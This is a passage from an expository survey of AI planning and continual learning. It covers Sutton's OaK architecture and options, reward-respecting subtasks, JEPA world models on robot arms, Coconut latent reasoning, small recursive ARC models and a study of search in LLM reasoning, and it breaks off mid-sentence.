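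Javed argues that synthetic data cannot always supply the missing knowledge in advance. To generate data that teaches a drone to navigate by echolocation, as a bat does, an expert would first have to work out what the right data is. The interviewers objected that self-driving cars learn well in simulators. Javed replied that engineers must have corrected those simulators several times after comparing them with real roads. He wants the agent to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

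The big world hypothesis is a strong reason to think an agent needs to keep learning facts, such as what its user prefers or how worn its motors are. It is less clear that the agent needs new concepts, since some concepts, such as those of arithmetic, are the same everywhere. To argue for new concepts, Javed relies on human examples. People who lose proprioception, the sense of how their body is positioned, can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Elite athletes have niche terms for some of the very specific things they do and no terms for others. A coach can't supply these concepts ready-made, because they depend on one person's body.

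Javed says that the skill of building new abstractions, learning world models and planning with them is "totally missing" in current systems. Sutton goes further, saying the field has no instances of learning a model and then planning with it, though he allows that there might be the odd counterexample. MuZero is a counterexample, since it learned a model of Atari games and searched with it. But it doesn't contradict Javed's narrower claim, which is about models that use abstractions the agent discovered for itself, because MuZero's model predicts the result of one action at a time.

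### Options and the planning equation

Sutton's abstractions in time are options. *OneDemo* (2026), a paper on learning from a single demonstration, gives the standard definition. An option has three parts:

- I, the set of states in which the agent may start it
- π, a policy that chooses the basic actions while the option is active
- β(s), the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s

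A basic action is then an option that always stops after one step. This lets a planner treat "step left" and "go to the lift" the same way, provided it has a model of each.

The model of an option has two parts. The reward part, r(s, o), is the total reward that the agent can expect between starting option o in state s and stopping. The other part, p(s′ | s, o), is the probability of stopping in state s′, reduced according to how long that takes. The reduction uses a discount rate γ, slightly below 1, so a state that the agent reaches after k steps counts γᵏ times as much. The planning equation is

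V(s) = max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) × V(s′) ]

where the sum covers all the states s′ in which the option might stop. The planner goes through the states one by one and replaces each value with the right-hand side, until the values settle.

Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor, ten steps from a door. Each step gives a reward of −0.01 for the battery power it uses, γ is 0.99, and the robot has just learned that the door has a value of 1 because a parcel is waiting there. If the robot plans with single steps, each update can spread this value back by only one cell. If the planner picks cells at random from the ten in the corridor, it needs about 100 updates on average before the door's value affects the estimate for the robot's cell.

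With an option for walking to the door, one update is enough to calculate the value of the robot's cell. The ten steps give a total discounted reward of −0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹), or about −0.096, and the door's value of 1 is discounted by 0.99¹⁰ to about 0.904. The cell's value is therefore −0.096 + 0.904 = 0.81. If a more urgent parcel raises the door's value to 5, another single update gives 4.43. The robot doesn't have to learn the walk again, because only the value of the destination has changed.

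Options also shrink a search tree, as macro-operators do. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must carry out three options to earn each of ten dollars. The search tree has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, leaves. Adding a fourth option that combines the other three reduces this to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Unlike a macro, an option can respond to what happens while it runs.

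### The OaK architecture

Neither calculation explains where the options come from. Sutton's proposed answer is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of his talk, describes a five-step process by which an agent would keep creating abstractions.

The agent first builds a new feature from ones it already has. The delivery robot might combine "near the lift" and "lift door open" into one feature that is high only when the robot can get in.

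The robot then sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where that feature is high, without anyone having to tell it that lifts matter.

The robot learns an option by practising the subtask. In this case, the option is a way of approaching the lift, waiting for the door and stopping when it opens.

The robot also learns a model of the option. From the mail room, for example, the model might predict a penalty of 0.3, a wait of about a minute and an 80 percent chance of ending in front of an open door.

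Finally, the robot plans with this model, using the equation above. It can now plan a trip to another floor as a handful of choices instead of hundreds of steps. It can also use the new option to define further features, such as "can get to the third floor quickly", and repeat the process one level higher.

These steps would run at the same time, while the agent works on its main task. In a summary of the talk, the blogger galtay adds that the agent would rank its features, pose subtasks only for the highly ranked ones, and track how useful everything has been so that it can remove what hasn't helped.

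An agent can test whether an option is useful by planning with it. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) defines a useful option as one whose model gives the maximum in the planning equation in at least one state, because only then does it affect the plan. In the corridor, before planning has propagated the parcel's value, a single step is worth −0.01 and the option is worth 0.81, so the option gives the maximum. An option that never does so only adds computation to planning. Sutton and colleagues want results like these to influence which models the agent plans with, which features it turns into subtasks, and eventually which features it builds.

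OaK is the most explicit design for meeting the three conditions. The agent would form features and options while it worked, keep those that helped, and use them to evaluate states and choose actions. Unlike DreamCoder, which learns only from solutions it has already found, an OaK agent could practise reaching the lift before it had ever used one in a successful delivery. It could therefore learn a unit that its first success depends on.

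Judging features by their plans is difficult, though, because an option saves planning only while the values are still changing. Once the planner has worked out every value in the corridor, a single step toward the door is also worth 0.81, and the option no longer improves anything. If the agent dropped every option that had stopped helping, it would no longer have the walk to the door when the next parcel arrived. Sutton and colleagues assume that the values never fully settle in a large world, which makes this less of a problem, but the agent still has to decide how long to keep an option that is only occasionally useful.

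*What Is Worth Representing?* (September 2026) describes a design that explicitly chooses which abstractions to keep. A slow component, the Curator, edits the agent's model of its current task and a library that lasts from one environment to the next. A faster component, the Actor, plans with that model to try to achieve a set of test goals. The Curator accepts a change only if its estimated value is positive and the Actor succeeds reliably with it. It also removes units from the library that are unreliable, redundant or useful for only one task. As in PRODIGY, a unit is kept only if it proves useful, but here the library carries over to new environments.

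### Reward-respecting subtasks

Sutton and colleagues built and tested the last four of OaK's five steps in 2022. They mainly asked what an agent should aim for when it practises. Earlier methods often set a subtask such as reaching a doorway as fast as possible, and ignored the reward from the main task. An agent trained this way may learn a short route that gives up too much of that reward to ever be worth taking.

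In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent collects the ordinary reward until it stops, and then receives a stopping value

z(s) = v(s) + (b − w) × x(s)

Here v(s) is the estimated value of the state on the main task, x(s) is the strength of the feature, and w is the feature's current weight in the value estimate. The bonus weight b is one of the highest values w has taken. Suppose the lift usually adds 0.1 to the value of a state but adds 0.9 on days with many deliveries upstairs. If the cell in front of the lift is currently worth 0.3, its stopping value is 0.3 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 1.1. The robot therefore practises reaching the lift before the busy days come.

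Without the bonus, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and solving it would probably teach the agent nothing new. The bonus also explains why only features whose weights change deserve a subtask: if a feature's weight never changes, the agent can learn its value once and doesn't need to plan for it again.

The first test used a grid of 72 cells that formed two rooms with a single opening between them. The agent started in one room and received +1 for reaching a goal in the other, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Each step in a grey area between the start and the opening gave a reward of −1. The best route goes around the grey area and has a discounted return of about 0.84 from the start, so the penalty for even one step through the area is larger than what the agent can gain.

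The agent learned its options and models from 50,000 steps of random movement. The reward-respecting option led around the grey area to the opening, while the shortest-path option went straight through. Compared with using single steps alone, adding the reward-respecting option made planning much faster. Adding the shortest-path option made it slower, which is an example of the utility problem caused by a single bad option. This was perhaps because the planner had to consider an extra choice in every state that was rarely part of a good route.

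The size of the bonus also mattered. With a bonus weight of 100, the agent learned to rush to the opening through the grey area, like the agent with the shortest-path subtask. Planning was still fast with a weight of 10. With a weight of 0.1, the option headed more directly for the goal, and planning was fast at first but slower later.

The second test had four rooms and four openings, and the agent moved in its chosen direction only two-thirds of the time. Sutton and colleagues compared four methods of finding options, each of which produced four options.

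| Method | What the agent learns to do | Speed of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting subtasks | Reach an opening while collecting reward | Fastest |
| Shortest-path subtasks | Reach an opening in the fewest steps | Second |
| Eigenoptions | Move along the main directions in which the map's cells connect, ignoring reward | Third |
| Option-critic | Maximise the main reward, with no subtask | Slowest |

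Option-critic did badly even though it takes the reward into account. It learns from the states the agent usually visits, so its options were often close to random elsewhere. This was a problem because the planner updated states from all over the map. Option-critic also had no stopping bonus to make its options differ from one another, and it rarely found four distinct, useful ones.

Planning with single steps alone eventually caught up with all four methods and ended slightly ahead. Sutton and colleagues think this difference may not matter, because they measured the planner's own estimates, some of which were higher than the best possible true value. The result still fits the corridor example. Options help a planner find a good answer sooner, but in a world this small, planning with single steps will eventually find one too.

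These experiments are good evidence that the choice of subtask matters, but much weaker evidence that an agent can discover its own concepts. Every cell had its own feature, and the researchers chose the openings as the places worth reaching, much as Korf chose how to divide up his puzzles. The agent also had about 700 random steps for every cell of the smaller grid, which would be impossible in a building or a city. And the stages of learning ran one after another, whereas in OaK they must run together so that later stages can correct earlier ones.

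### Learning without forgetting

Sutton doesn't claim to have solved these problems. According to galtay, he rated OaK's parts in his talk, with ratings ranging from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". He said some parts would be finished if deep networks could learn continually.

Ordinary networks can't do this reliably. When a model trains on a single new example, every weight that contributed to the error shifts, including weights that store unrelated knowledge. Researchers call the resulting loss of knowledge catastrophic forgetting. Companies can reduce it by collecting examples from many people and training on them together. Javed says Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its Tab model this way, and he counts it as a form of continual learning. But a robot or a personal assistant has only its own stream of experience, and can't wait for thousands of others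 to have similar experiences.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". His remedy begins with a separate step size for every weight, which controls how far that weight moves in response to an error. If a correction would move two weights by 1 each, step sizes of 0.1 and 0.0001 reduce those changes to 0.1 and 0.0001. Most weights in a large network would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them.

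The agent also has to learn the step sizes. IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992, does this for simple networks by comparing each new correction to a weight with that weight's recent corrections. If the corrections keep going in the same direction, the weight is changing too slowly, so IDBD increases its step size. If they alternate between up and down, the weight is probably responding to noise, so IDBD decreases its step size.

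Step sizes protect old knowledge but don't create anything new, so Sutton also proposes continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Backpropagation is the usual way of working out how each weight contributed to an error. A network's random initial weights give it a wide variety of units to develop, but training gradually uses this variety up, and the network may eventually have few unspecialised units left for learning something different. Continual backpropagation keeps adding units with new random weights. Ordinary training then tests these units by developing the ones that help.

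This is a generate-and-test search for features, and it comes close to meeting the first condition because new units can form at any time. Its weakness as a source of concepts is that it generates units at random. With 1,000 existing features, there are about 166 million combinations of three, and a random unit is unlikely to match the one that matters. Training can improve a unit that is nearly right, but it can do little for one that is useless from the start. Like the search for moves, the search for features needs some idea of what to try. OaK ranks features after the agent has built them, but it does not yet have a policy for proposing good ones.

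Sutton said he hopes to get the combination of learned step sizes and new units working in the next couple of years. Continual backpropagation is therefore evidence that a network can keep a supply of fresh units, but not that those units would become the kind of features OaK needs.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build this architecture. Both had worked at Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. The company's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

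Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's technology, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton says computing efficiency doubles every 18 months, or increases about 100-fold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need about 20 by then. This assumes that the trend continues and that the algorithms exist.

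Oak Lab's first research post addresses the step-size problem. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes a comparison of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, with NetworkIDBD, a version of IDBD for neural networks. When some inputs predicted the outcome and others were only noise, the standard method attributed each error to all the weights and fit the noise, while NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern. The result is useful for an agent that learns from a noisy stream of data, but it concerns how to weigh signals the agent already has. Forming new abstractions is a later part of the plan.

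Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest-ever first round of venture funding, according to Fortune (2026). Lightspeed and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part (SiliconANGLE, *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’*, 2026). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, including Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, 2026). Yann LeCun has also raised more than a billion dollars, for a laboratory that pursues world models instead of language models.

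Silver says he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Folha de Pernambuco reported that his company, Ineffable, was working in secret and planned to build agents that learn continually by trial and error inside learned world models. The funding announcements describe its aims and resources but not its method, so they don't show how Ineffable would form abstractions or whether it would use options. Investors are mostly relying on Silver's record, but AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaProof all worked in domains with exact rules.

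### Language models as a starting point

Alfred Lin, one of the interviewers from Sequoia Capital, raised the main objection with Sutton and Javed. He said that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but people today can learn what others discovered in that time, and can learn it much faster at school than they could from experience. A language model similarly gives an agent knowledge that people have already discovered.

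Starting with a language model can make rewards much easier to find. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps, with ten choices at each, and the agent gets a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so it may never see a reward to learn from. If a language model gives each correct step a probability of one half, the agent succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then improve it. A reward-respecting subtask could also help by breaking the task into parts, but only if the agent has already found the right features.

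AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, but it played almost a billion moves in three days, assuming about 200 per game. A robot that acted once a second would need 31 years to take as many actions. An agent that learns from real experience can't act that fast, so it has to learn far more from each step. This is one reason Sutton wants it to plan with a learned model. AlphaProof, to which Silver contributed, started instead from human text and proofs.

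Sutton and Javed accept much of this. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict, although in practice researchers who valued human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. He expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, rather than train each robot from scratch. Javed does not object to training a model on text first. He says his only big disagreement is that "we don't let them learn after that".

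On this version of the view, a language model could be the first stage of an agent like OaK. Javed thinks a company would have to train a new foundation model from scratch with his algorithms, rather than switch an existing model to them, because the step sizes have to be learned along with the knowledge. That would be an expensive test of an unproven method, and Javed warns that results would almost certainly get worse before they got better. He thinks this is why large companies won't try it. But an approach that will never work also gives poor early results, so Oak Lab will need smaller experiments that can distinguish a method that will improve from one that won't.

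Silver's position is less compatible with this reply, because he sees language models as fundamentally limited by the human knowledge they are built on. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at his former employer, still see a lot of potential in such models, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. AlphaGo Zero shows that an agent can go beyond human ideas when it starts without them, but not that starting with them would have prevented this. AlphaProof started with a great many human ideas and solved a problem that almost every contestant at the olympiad failed to solve.

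Sutton has a different complaint, that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. This applies more to next-token training than to systems in which a program scores the model's attempts, such as FunSearch or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It still applies to tasks that no program can score, which include most of what a robot or an assistant does.

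A language model might help OaK most with feature construction, the part for which Sutton has the least to offer. The model already has some internal representation of lifts, doors, keys and queues, and an agent given these representations could pose sensible subtasks from the start. The agent would need another source for features that no text describes, such as movements that athletes have no name for.

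## Planning and reasoning in learned internal representations

A neural network represents every state as a list of numbers, so it can represent a movement that has no name. Some researchers want AI systems to plan and reason directly with these internal states and use words mainly to communicate with people. They argue that text leaves out most of what matters about the physical world, while raw data such as video contains far more detail than a decision needs.

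### MuZero's learned rules

AlphaZero relies on a separate program for the rules of the game. MuZero learns its own substitute. Schrittwieser and colleagues divide its network into three functions:

- h turns what the agent has observed so far, such as the board or recent screen images, into a hidden state
- g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state
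- f takes a hidden state and returns the move probabilities p and the value v

The search looks three moves ahead by applying h once and g three times, without computing the resulting board or screen.

Training uses records of the agent's past games. The program encodes one observation, then feeds g the next five actions the agent took. After each action, it compares the predicted reward with the actual reward, the predicted value with the later outcome, and the predicted move probabilities with the share of search visits each move received. The loss is the sum of these errors.

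MuZero's loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the screen. In a racing game where clouds drift across the sky, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict the clouds. MuZero can give the same hidden state to two screens that differ only in their clouds, because the rewards, values and best moves are the same for both.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Its learned model of Go still worked well in searches of ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as those in training. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers. Search helped much less in Atari than in Go. The gains levelled off at around 100 rounds of search, and the policy already played well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari.

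Which details MuZero leaves out of its hidden states depends on the reward it learns from. If a new version of the racing game gave points for driving in the shade, the clouds would matter, but the hidden states might contain no information about them. An agent that will face many different goals needs some other way to decide which details to keep.

### LeCun's proposal

LeCun proposes that learned representations keep whatever is predictable. In lecture slides, LeCun (2022) divides an agent into six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how it will change. A cost module scores each state's "discomfort", and an actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

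According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the design assumes that every module is differentiable, meaning a program can easily calculate how a small change in the module's input would change its output. The planner can therefore start with a rough sequence of actions, calculate how a slight change to each one would affect the predicted cost, and adjust them all together. This is gradient descent again, but it changes the planned actions instead of the weights. It suits a robot arm, which can move a little more or a little less, but not chess, where no move lies halfway between two others.

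Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) explain that the cost has a fixed part and a trainable part:

cost(s) = Σ uᵢ × ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ × TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms are built-in drives, which might include avoiding collisions or keeping the battery charged. The TC terms form a critic that serves as a value function, and the agent trains it on the states and costs in its memory. The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it could give charging more weight when a robot's battery is nearly flat.

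The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has an encoder E, which turns data into a representation, and a predictor P. If y is a video and x is the same video with parts missing, training reduces

loss = | P(E(x)) − E(y) |

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) gives the example of a field of grass. A model that generates video has to place every blade, even though nobody could predict where each one goes. A JEPA's encoder can leave the blades out of the representation, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them.

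The loss alone doesn't stop the encoder from turning every video into the same list of zeros, which would make the prediction perfect but the representation useless. MuZero avoids this problem because it couldn't predict different rewards from identical states. A JEPA needs a safeguard, so in V-JEPA 2 a slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the targets. The training step adjusts the encoder and predictor but not the copy.

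LeCun thinks that this kind of learning can teach a system more than text can. At a conference in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Comparing amounts of data can't settle whether he is right, since JEPA itself assumes that much visual detail isn't worth keeping. Text also records what people have already worked out, including many abstractions that a child might not form even after years of watching the world.

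### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with 1 billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then kept it fixed and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. The predictor also takes an action as input, given as seven numbers for the changes in the robot hand's position, orientation and grip. The robot video had no labels for the tasks or for whether the robot had succeeded.

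The user specifies a task with a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for actions a that minimise

energy = | P(a, current state) − E(goal picture) |

The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random and uses the predictor to estimate the result of each. It then draws new candidates from around the best ones and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture, and the process starts again. In this experiment, the planner looked only one action ahead.

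The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The table gives the average success rate in percent. Octo, the comparison system, learned to imitate demonstrations.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
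| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

The robot worked in unfamiliar laboratories without any training there, which is impressive, but its exact success rates are less certain. It did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, which suggests that chance or differences in the set-up had a large effect. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well.

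Predicting representations was also much faster than predicting video. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. Cosmos also failed all its pick-and-place trials.

For pick-and-place, however, the researchers gave the planner two extra pictures, one of the hand grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner aimed for the first picture for four steps, the second for ten, and the picture of the final goal for four. The researchers had therefore already divided the task into parts, as Korf did for Rubik's Cube.

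### Learning to plan at several levels

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a paper from Meta and several universities, shows how much those pictures mattered. With only the final picture, the V-JEPA 2-AC planner failed all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. To move a cup, a robot first has to reach for it, which may take the hand further from where it should end up. A planner that tries to get closer to the goal picture at every step never makes such a detour.

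The paper addresses this by adding a second, upper world model that predicts further ahead. During training, a network compresses each stretch of movement into a macro-action of four numbers, and the upper model learns to predict its result. Unlike an option, a macro-action has no policy or stopping rule of its own. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal, and the first predicted state becomes the lower planner's target. With this addition, the robot succeeded in 70 percent of trials with the cup and 60 percent with the box.

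Longer steps reduce the number of predictions that build on earlier predictions. Looking two seconds ahead takes up to 16 predictions by the lower model but one by the upper. The lower model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the upper model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. Compressing the small movements into macro-actions also helped the planner, which reached the goal in the hardest of a set of simulated mazes 83 percent of the time with macro-actions and 37 percent when it had to search over the full list of small movements.

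π0.5, a rival robot model that takes instructions in words, did almost as well with the cup, succeeding in 68 percent of trials, but it succeeded in only 36 percent with the box. It had learned from about 77 times as much data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that world models learn efficiently than that robots need them.

Both levels of this system describe the world in the same way, whereas LeCun's design calls for higher levels that are more abstract as well as slower. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first such hierarchy within the JEPA approach. Each level has its own encoder, which takes the representation from the level below as input. Each level also predicts twice as far ahead as the one below it, and all the levels learn together.

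One test was AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze using images. The lowest level represented both the robot's location and the pose of its legs. Higher levels kept the location but dropped much of the detail about the legs, because an encoder can lower its loss by leaving out what is hard to predict. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses a corridor, so their pose is hard to predict far ahead.

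The planner reached the goal in 18 percent of trials with one level, 39 percent with two, 73 percent with three and 63 percent with four. When Zhang and colleagues had it plan only at the lowest level but measure the distance to the goal in the third level's representation, it succeeded in only 22 percent of trials. A three-level hierarchy with a single shared representation succeeded a little over half as often as the three-level H-JEPA. Intermediate targets and abstract representations therefore helped most when combined.

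The abstraction didn't appear in the tasks of pushing a block or moving a cube, where everything changed at roughly the same rate and the higher levels discarded little. Three levels did worse than one at pushing the block, probably because the short recordings left less data for training the upper levels.

The features that are easiest to predict are also not always the ones that matter. On videos of real robots in many different rooms, the encoder kept the background, which is easy to predict, and discarded the robot. The resulting plans were useless until Zhang and colleagues added a loss that trained each level to infer the action from two successive states.

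Some mathematical ideas are predictable in the same way. In the domino puzzle, placing a domino never changes the difference between the numbers of uncovered black and white squares. An encoder trained to predict could in principle discover this quantity and so arrive at the idea of a "balanced" shape. But the colour of the table under the board never changes either, and the prediction loss alone does not favour one over the other.

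### AMI Labs and the missing parts

AMI Labs, which LeCun founded after leaving Meta in late 2025, had no product or research results when it raised its first $1.03 billion, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September 2026, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, still described it as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

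H-JEPA, which AMI researchers developed with universities and published in October 2026, is AMI's most relevant result so far. At least in simulation, it provides the learned hierarchy that was long the main gap in LeCun's design. Zhang and colleagues only compared its plans with recordings of real robots, and they name control of a physical robot as the next step. Each level also takes steps of a fixed length, whereas a person's step, such as "get to the airport", lasts as long as the journey takes. Zhang and colleagues suggest variable lengths as future work.

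Planning also still takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that H-JEPA's search uses 25 to 800 initial action sequences per level and adjusts them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces those rounds with a network that proposes actions in a single pass, then selects the best of several proposals. Like AlphaZero, it uses a learned policy to narrow the search.

The largest missing part is the cost module. In all these experiments, the cost is the distance to a goal that a person has supplied, usually as a picture. None of the systems has built-in drives, a critic that learns from experience or a configurator that chooses the next goal. A picture of the goal is easy to provide for a cup on a table, but it may not exist for an unsolved problem, because nobody knows what the solution looks like.

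Transformer explains that such models could in theory simulate cause and effect beyond the physical world and break a goal, such as entering a new market, into smaller steps. The published tests involve mazes, blocks and robot arms. They are good evidence that learned states help an agent plan its movements, but they don't yet provide much evidence about general reasoning.

### Coconut and reasoning without words

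A language model can also reason in internal states. In an ordinary chain of thought, the last layer produces a vector (a list of numbers), which the model uses to choose the next token. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that skips the token and feeds the vector back in as the next input. After several such steps, the model writes its answer in words.

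This widens the channel from the top layer to the bottom, whose narrowness was one of the limits in Byrnes's argument about fixed weights. A token carries about 17 bits. A vector of 768 numbers, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, has room for 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number, although a network can't use all of them reliably.

A vector may also hold several branches of a search at once. Suppose a model is looking for a route from A to G, and roads lead from A to B, C and D. If it writes "go to B", it has committed itself to B. The vector before that choice still contains something like

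0.5 × B + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × D

where each letter stands for a direction in the network's internal space. When Coconut feeds this vector back, the next pass can add the places that all three roads lead to. Hao and colleagues describe this as a breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one level before it goes deeper. They report that Coconut beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search. It was less accurate on school-level word problems.

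The number of branches still grows exponentially. With three options at each step, there are 243 branches after five steps, and the more branches share a vector, the more weakly each is represented. The method should work best where different branches lead to the same state. On a map with 40 towns, for example, the vector never has to represent more than 40 places, however many routes connect them.

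Training a model to reason in vectors is also harder than training it to reason in words. When a text is already written, a model can learn from all its tokens at once, but Coconut has to compute its vectors one after another. Reinforcement learning with GRPO is harder too, because GRPO compares different attempts at the same problem, and the differences come from sampling tokens at random. A vector fed straight back into the model is the same every time, so without added noise, the attempts don't differ until the model starts writing.

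Coconut's training begins with written chains of thought and gradually replaces the first steps with vectors. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests both Coconut and a related method called CODI, in which a model learns to match the internal states of a teacher that reasons in words. In both methods, the model learns to imitate reasoning that has already been put into words, so it may pack those steps into less space without forming any concept that the text lacked.

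Evidence from larger models is scarce. The 2026 study used models with up to 4 billion weights, and the model described earlier that backtracked without written reasoning was slightly smaller.

### Small networks that revise their answers

Two much smaller models attracted attention in 2025 because they did well on ARC-AGI puzzles without training on text. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million weights and two connected modules, one fast and one slow. The fast module updates its state several times for each update of the slow one. The network then produces a complete answer and begins another round from the state it has reached.

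HRM's developers reported 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize measured 32 percent on puzzles it keeps private, and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It then tested variants of the model to see which parts mattered. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size gave a score within about five points of the full model's. Adding a single round of revision to a model that had none raised the score by about 13 points. Repeated refinement therefore contributed much more to the result than the hierarchy did.

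The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published later that year, replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights. The network keeps a draft answer y and a working state z. It updates z six times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses z to improve y, and repeats the cycle. TRM scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Large language models, which have vastly more weights, have since scored far higher on both.

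Revision is useful for these puzzles because a mistake in one corner of a grid may become visible only when the rest is complete. Unlike a language model, TRM can change any part of its answer on the next pass.

### New representations during a problem

MuZero and the JEPA planners learn their representations in training, and their weights stay fixed while they plan. The closest they come to forming a new abstraction during planning is an intermediate target in H-JEPA. The upper level creates this target for the current problem, and it changes what the lower level does. But the target describes only one situation, and the next round of planning replaces it, so a robot that works out that it has to go around a wall will have to work it out again the next time.

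Coconut's vectors last longer, because later steps can attend to them, but only until the context ends. The method has no mechanism for identifying a useful vector and saving it for another problem.

HRM and TRM come closer to meeting the three conditions. Before answering a test puzzle, they train on its solved examples and learn a vector specific to that puzzle. The network then receives only this vector and the new grid, so the vector and the weights must contain the puzzle's rule. The system forms this representation from the new puzzle, keeps it and uses it. However, each vector belongs to a single puzzle, whereas a reusable concept would have to help with later puzzles. ARC Prize also found that training on other puzzles contributed relatively little to HRM's score.

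If an agent saved such vectors in a library, as DreamCoder saves functions, further training could change what they represent, because a vector has meaning only for the network that produced it. A function that sorts a list, by contrast, does the same thing however much the system learns afterwards. An agent that kept learning would have to retrain or translate its old vectors, or else store its concepts in words or code.

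## Do language models already search, and does reinforcement learning give them new abilities?

Adding search to a language model is less useful if the model already searches well in its chain of thought, and a new way of learning is less urgent if reinforcement learning already gives models new abilities. Experiments suggest that reasoning models consider real alternatives but may make little use of the moves they write out far ahead. They also suggest that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, although the usual test can't distinguish a new idea from a better choice among old ones.

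### How far ahead a written search looks

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another. The board has four rows and nine columns, a player may take any empty cell, and four pieces in a line win. The researchers chose the game partly because the models' training data probably contains much less about it than about chess, so the models can't rely as much on memory.

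Fourteen of the models show their full reasoning, which provided 9,696 chains of thought. GPT-5 turned each one into a tree of the moves mentioned in it. For example, if a model wrote that it could play in the centre and that the opponent would then answer on the left or the right, the tree had one branch with two replies below it. A person also built trees by hand for 140 of the chains, and their average similarity to GPT-5's trees was 0.956, where 1 means identical.

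Models that examined more moves won more games. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, also did better at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its success. Once this was accounted for, searching deeper made no measurable difference. The models' longest lines averaged only 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately, while earlier research put human players at four to six. This comparison is rough because the earlier research inferred depth from people's moves, not from written reasoning.

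Chen and colleagues then tested how the tree leads to a choice. They used a simple value function that counts each player's unfinished lines and pieces near the centre, and fitted its weights to each language model's play. They combined it with four possible rules:

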